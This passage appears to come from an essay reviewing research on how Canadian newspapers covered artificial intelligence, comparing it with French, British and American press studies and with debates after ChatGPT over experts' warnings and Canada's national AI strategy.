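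The scandals are harder to explain this way, because the same short-staffed press that accepted Element AI's promises also covered years of opposition to Sidewalk Labs, a project that failed. Dandurand and colleagues answer that newspapers criticised such cases individually without questioning the belief that AI was inevitable and good for the economy. They think even the more frequent reports of failures in 2020 and 2021 did little to change that belief. Blottiere adds that AI developers adjusted in response to controversies, which may help explain how the larger effort survived.

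This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. If silence shows that debate has frozen and criticism shows only that it will freeze later, no coverage could count against the theory. The disputes that the journalists listed better support a narrower claim, that newspapers argued about uses of AI but rarely about the national programme. Sidewalk Labs and Clearview were both American-owned, so critics could attack them without questioning Mila, the Vector Institute or their public funding. Years of prominent reporting on whether Canada was spending that money well would count against this narrower claim, but the team found little.

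### Advice to newsrooms

The study ends with five recommendations. Dandurand and colleagues want newsrooms to invest in technology journalism and look beyond the economic angle to the inequalities and injustices that AI creates. Journalists should stop treating AI as a prophecy and separate what it has achieved from what people expect of it. They should also trace the money through the public bodies that distribute it and the academics, companies, consultants and politicians around them, and use a wider range of sources. Finally, the study recommends that journalists, newsrooms and data teams work together, because coverage that lacks either technical or social knowledge is likely to be inaccurate or naive. Dandurand and colleagues add that being critical of AI does not mean opposing its development.

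Technology desks and data teams cost money, which the team says newspapers lack. Checking whether a product exists before describing what it will do costs far less. To help journalists find sources, the team planned a database, in English and French, of Canadian social scientists who study AI. It would help a freelancer with an article due the next day, who can only call people whose numbers they already have.

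## Does the finding hold in other countries and after 2021?

The emphasis on business seems to hold in the project's other three countries, but the published evidence is limited. The final report's summary in GEPRIS, the German Research Foundation's project database, describes how economic narratives dominated early discussion of AI in both media and policy. The media often wrote about business opportunities and technical advances instead of treating AI as contested. The summary doesn't break these findings down by country.

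The accompanying list of publications includes no study that applies one method to newspapers in all four countries. The University of Bremen's list of the German team's work includes conference talks about the media, but the team's articles are mostly about policy and AI in communication. The British paper in the special issue listed by Human-IST relies on a community of experts, not newspapers.

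The project did publish a different kind of four-country comparison. For *A tale of two controversies* (2026), Poletti, Marres and colleagues asked experts online between 2021 and 2023 which disputes over AI from the previous decade were important but possibly overlooked. Many named what the team calls "frictions", meaning problems with a particular system in a particular place, such as image recognition in a workplace. Others named ChatGPT and similar tools, which they connected loosely with many subjects. The team describes this as a shift from deep to wide controversies, and thinks the deep ones are more useful to democracy because they involve organised groups with something specific at stake.

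The answers provide evidence from outside the press that there were disputes to report, which a study of cold controversies needs. They don't show what newspapers printed.

### France

Crépel (2023), in *Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA*, reports the French team's count of 45,608 articles from 281 French sources, published between the start of 2011 and the start of 2021. Four people labelled the headlines and opening paragraphs of 2,000 articles as neutral, critical or promising, and the team used a text classifier to sort the whole collection. The classifier labelled 71 per cent of the articles neutral, 20 per cent promising and 9 per cent critical.

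In a check of 200 articles, the classifier was right 79 per cent of the time, but fewer than half of its labels for the rarest category, almost certainly criticism, were correct. Its mistakes partly cancelled out. The published scores imply that it labelled about 41 of the 200 articles promising and 19 critical, while human readers found 48 and 16. If those articles are typical, the true ratio of promising to critical articles was closer to three to one. The Canadian team never scored its articles for tone, so it has no comparable measurement to support its claim about optimism.

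In *Reclaiming artificial intelligence accounts*, Gourlet, Ricci and Crépel (2024) sorted the French press's stories about AI into four genres, then worked with 25 people who use or build AI. The participants' accounts of their own work raised a more varied set of problems than the press stories did. Specialists interviewed in Canada also saw more to debate than newspaper coverage suggested.

*Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, a separate study by Tsimpoukis, examined 13,795 articles published in nine French national newspapers between January 2012 and June 2022. Technology companies and government figures dominated the coverage. The number of articles jumped in 2018, when President Macron announced a national AI strategy, much as Canadian coverage grew around the federal strategy of 2017. Half of the articles came from two business newspapers, *Les Échos* and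 *La Tribune*, so the strong economic emphasis is partly a result of the selection, which makes the study harder to compare with the Canadian research.

From 2020, however, the French papers divided along political lines. Those on the left and centre-left (*L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix*) wrote more about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while those on the right and centre-right (*Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune*) wrote more about innovation and the economy. Trials of facial recognition at the Nice carnival in 2019 had helped start the argument.

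The team compared its five Canadian publications by language, not by politics, so it could have missed a split like the French one.

### Britain and the United States

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen cites the Canadian report alongside an older British study, published in 2018 by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Nielsen directed the institute and co-wrote the study. Nearly 60 per cent of the British articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry also supplied 33 per cent of the individual sources, almost twice the share from universities.

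Nielsen calls the Canadian situation "very similar". Canadian coverage was also optimistic and attentive to business, but the experts newspapers named most were university scientists. Many of them also held posts in companies or publicly funded institutes, so the comparison depends on whether a researcher classifies someone like Yoshua Bengio under academia or industry.

Nielsen also cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, which found that coverage of AI was mostly positive and emphasized economics. This supports the Canadian finding but makes a purely Canadian explanation less convincing. If newspapers in many countries wrote about AI this way, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as understaffed newsrooms and a steady supply of company announcements, than national pride in Hinton and Bengio.

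*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides the best evidence against the claim that news media generally hype AI. It examined 208 articles about AI that three American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022, a period that overlaps the last six months of the Canadian sample. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, including whether it emphasised benefits or costs.

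| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| All three | 208 | 46% | 37% |

Articles rarely used grand language about revolutions and more often reported that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Over half mentioned technical shortcomings. Articles that mainly discussed benefits slightly outnumbered those that mainly discussed costs, but only because of the *Wall Street Journal*. In the other two newspapers together, 46 per cent of articles mainly discussed costs and 34 per cent benefits. The choice of newspapers could matter as much in Canada, where the *Globe and Mail* supplied the most articles.

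Vicsek and colleagues also tested something close to the Canadian team's explanation. They recorded whether the people cited in each article had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and they included university researchers who were developing it among those who did. Of the articles in which everyone cited had a stake, 71 per cent mainly emphasised benefits, compared with 12 per cent of those that cited no one with a stake or no one at all. Some of this gap must come from reporters choosing sources to suit a story they had already planned, but the result still supports the Canadian team's advice to look beyond the people who build the technology.

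Reporters could also add criticism of their own when they cited only people with a stake. Among these articles, 38 per cent of those in the *New York Times* mainly discussed drawbacks, compared with 7 per cent in the *Wall Street Journal*.

Another study, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, covers AI reporting in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less simple promotion than a running drama in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggled over AI. The coverage presented AI's arrival as certain but its effects as uncertain. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change.

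Magalhães nevertheless thinks that journalists served large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who opposed it outright. The Canadian reporters also listed AI's permanence among the things nobody disputed. News coverage can be full of worry about AI without discussing whether to have it, so the narrower Canadian finding, about what the papers left undebated, applies more widely than the claim about optimism.

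### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eleven months after the Canadian sample ends. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that coverage in a sample of news websites rose from an average of 132 articles a month in the six months before the release to 842 a month afterwards. Some outlets had barely covered AI before then. A habit that business reporters formed in the 2010s may not carry over to the many other journalists who now write about AI.

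The tone is harder to summarise. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), a study of English-language articles from 703 outlets, found that coverage was optimistic overall but more reserved in articles about regulation and security. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish opinion articles, describes earlier research in which American coverage focused more on business, and British and Australian coverage more on regulation and security.

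At least one relevant study covers Canada. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) analyses how the *Globe and Mail* and the British weekly *The Economist* wrote about ChatGPT, and finds significant hype in both. This suggests that the *Globe*'s coverage of AI was still enthusiastic after ChatGPT arrived. But the study is a close reading of language in two publications, written with universities in mind, so it can't show whether business still dominated Canadian coverage or whether critics appeared more often.

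### When the leading experts became worried

In 2023, the two best-known scientists in the Canadian articles, whom the Canadian team had treated as promoters of AI, were warning that it could be catastrophic. In March, Bengio signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers.

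Dandurand and colleagues responded in April 2023 that reporters were still letting a few computer scientists decide what the public should expect from AI. They said speculation about the distant future overshadowed harms that researchers had already documented, including racism, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in large companies. They also thought the letter divided AI into a dangerous kind and a "responsible" kind, which made the "responsible" kind look better than it deserved.

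McKelvey repeated the criticism the following year in *(Un)stable diffusions*, written with Redden and colleagues (2024). They argue that the letter shaped months of coverage, and they use Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power as much as its advertising does. Neither article counts stories about the letter or about present harms. It is plausible that the letter crowded out coverage of present harms for a few weeks in 2023, but the newspaper study can't support that claim because its data ended before then.

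The split between distant and present dangers is older than the letter. Crépel's slides also describe an earlier French project on the British and American press, which found 2,091 critical articles among 29,342 from 2015 to 2019. About half concerned robots and imagined domination or destruction in a vague, remote future. The other half concerned algorithms and discrimination, censorship or surveillance in the present. In those years, at least, criticism about the distant future had not replaced criticism about present harms.

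The letter's supporters also had different reasons for backing it. For *Doom, Inc*, an investigation for the Canadian business site The Logic, Brownell (2023) interviewed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher who had signed the letter because he was worried about job losses and companies taking people's data. Brena refused to sign a later statement about human extinction, partly because he thought it drew attention away from harms like these. Bengio told Brownell that such letters were needed to counter both immediate and potential threats.

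There is a good case for giving the warnings prominence. The Canadian team argued that scientists like Bengio have a vested interest in AI's success, but a warning that might slow the field runs against that interest. People who know the technology best are also well placed to notice dangers early. Bengio told Patriquin in December 2025 that scientists have a duty to follow trends in their field, warn the public and policymakers of significant risks, and help find solutions (*They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*). If the danger is real, waiting for researchers to document the harm would mean acting too late.

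But being an expert in building neural networks doesn't mean knowing how societies will use them, and the experts disagree. Richard Sutton, the third of Canada's celebrated AI pioneers, told Brownell that he had refused Bengio's request to sign the pause letter. Sutton had read the main authors on the subject and said, "I look for it, and I do not see an argument." A reporter who interviews only Bengio and Hinton will miss this disagreement, just as one who interviewed only them in 2017 would have missed the objections to the boom.

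Brownell's article examined funding, as the Canadian team had recommended. It traced grants from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, to groups behind both public statements, and reported the Future of Life Institute's reply that it had received nothing from the foundation since 2020. The article gave some of the people warning about AI the kind of scrutiny that newspapers had rarely given the promoters of Canadian AI.

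Patriquin reports a complaint opposite to the Canadian team's, from several people in the industry who told him that Bengio and Hinton had damaged Canada's reputation and slowed its use of AI. One was Nicole Janssen, an entrepreneur who sits with Bengio on the council that advises the government. Patriquin also recalls hearing Bengio say in April 2023 that chatbots could become as destructive as nuclear bombs in as little as two years, and notes that nothing of the kind had happened by the end of 2025.

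It is fair to criticize a prediction that did not come true by its date, and the Canadian team makes the same criticism of optimistic forecasts. The claim about slow adoption is much weaker. Patriquin's evidence is a survey that ranked Canada low for AI training and literacy but did not test the cause. *La Presse* also reported low use of AI among Quebec businesses in 2022, before either scientist had become known for warnings of catastrophe.

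Bengio's defence included a business argument that safety makes AI reliable and that lasting growth requires reliability. By then, both the industry and its best-known critic were making an economic case for AI.

### Open disputes in Canada

By 2025, Canadians were arguing openly about the national programme itself. That October, the federal government held a 30-day consultation on a new AI strategy and received 64,600 responses to 26 questions. It used four AI models, including one from the Canadian company Cohere, to read the responses and identify common themes, and published a summary in February 2026. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) criticised what the government left unsaid about the results.

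The government also appointed a 28-member expert task force. In a report for the task force, the founder of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warned that pursuing AI without public confidence would risk both the government's investments and the public's trust. When the strategy appeared in June 2026, Unpublished said in a headline that experts hated it.

These examples show that reporters could find dissenting views and that some reached readers, but they can't show how common dissent was in the coverage. A few critical articles among thousands of reports on new products would be consistent with the old pattern.

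McKelvey has become more interested in what happens to dissent once officials invite it. *AI policymaking as drama*, which he and Powell published in December 2024, reflects on their part in consultations in Britain and Canada. They accept that consultations give experts a chance to influence policy, but argue that ideas of inevitability and hype still come to dominate. On this view, 64,600 responses don't amount to a debate if the main decision has already been made. The government's summary is an obvious case to examine, though it appeared more than a year after their article.

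McKelvey and colleagues also revised the account of the press, and now describe four common ways of talking about AI (hype, scandal, inevitability and silence), with hype the most prominent. The revised account covers the scandals that fitted awkwardly into the earlier theory, but almost any coverage would fall under one of the four. Kate Miltner reached a more specific result by studying coverage of Lensa, an early app that used AI to make profile pictures. Miltner found that articles reported the app's harms but presented them as just the way things are, which encouraged resignation.

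Most major Canadian news organisations are now a party to one of the disputes over AI, having sued OpenAI over its use of their work. McKelvey and colleagues see the press as one of the few institutions able to contest the story of AI as a beneficial industrial revolution. Publishers once gained little from challenging that story, but now they have a financial reason to do so. Their reporting could improve as a result, or it could merely concentrate on the one harm that affects them.

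### Did events prove the optimists right?

AI has become far more capable since 2021. Patriquin reports that ChatGPT grew from an estimated 100 million monthly users in early 2023 to 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Newspapers that told readers in 2016 that AI would be important were right, and the field as a whole was more than hype.

What other companies built later doesn't show whether the reporters had done their job. A reporter who had asked Element AI, or the Quebec factory with the unfinished deep learning system, for a working product would have been right to doubt them.

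The same distinction applies to the American newspapers, though they emphasised AI's limits in the year before ChatGPT. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned mass job losses. This coverage was a poor guide to the next few years, but the *New York Times* was accurate when it reported in 2021 that IBM's Watson system, which people had already paid for, had not lived up to its promises.

Canadian readers had also heard the more specific promise that public money would turn scientific leadership into national prosperity. ChatGPT came from an American company, although its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, was Canadian. Benjamin Bergen, then the outgoing head of the Council of Canadian Innovators, told Patriquin that the country had "absolutely missed some big opportunities in AI development". The technology's success makes the question newspapers seldom asked about the funding more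 pressing, because there was far more to gain than even the optimists could show at the time.
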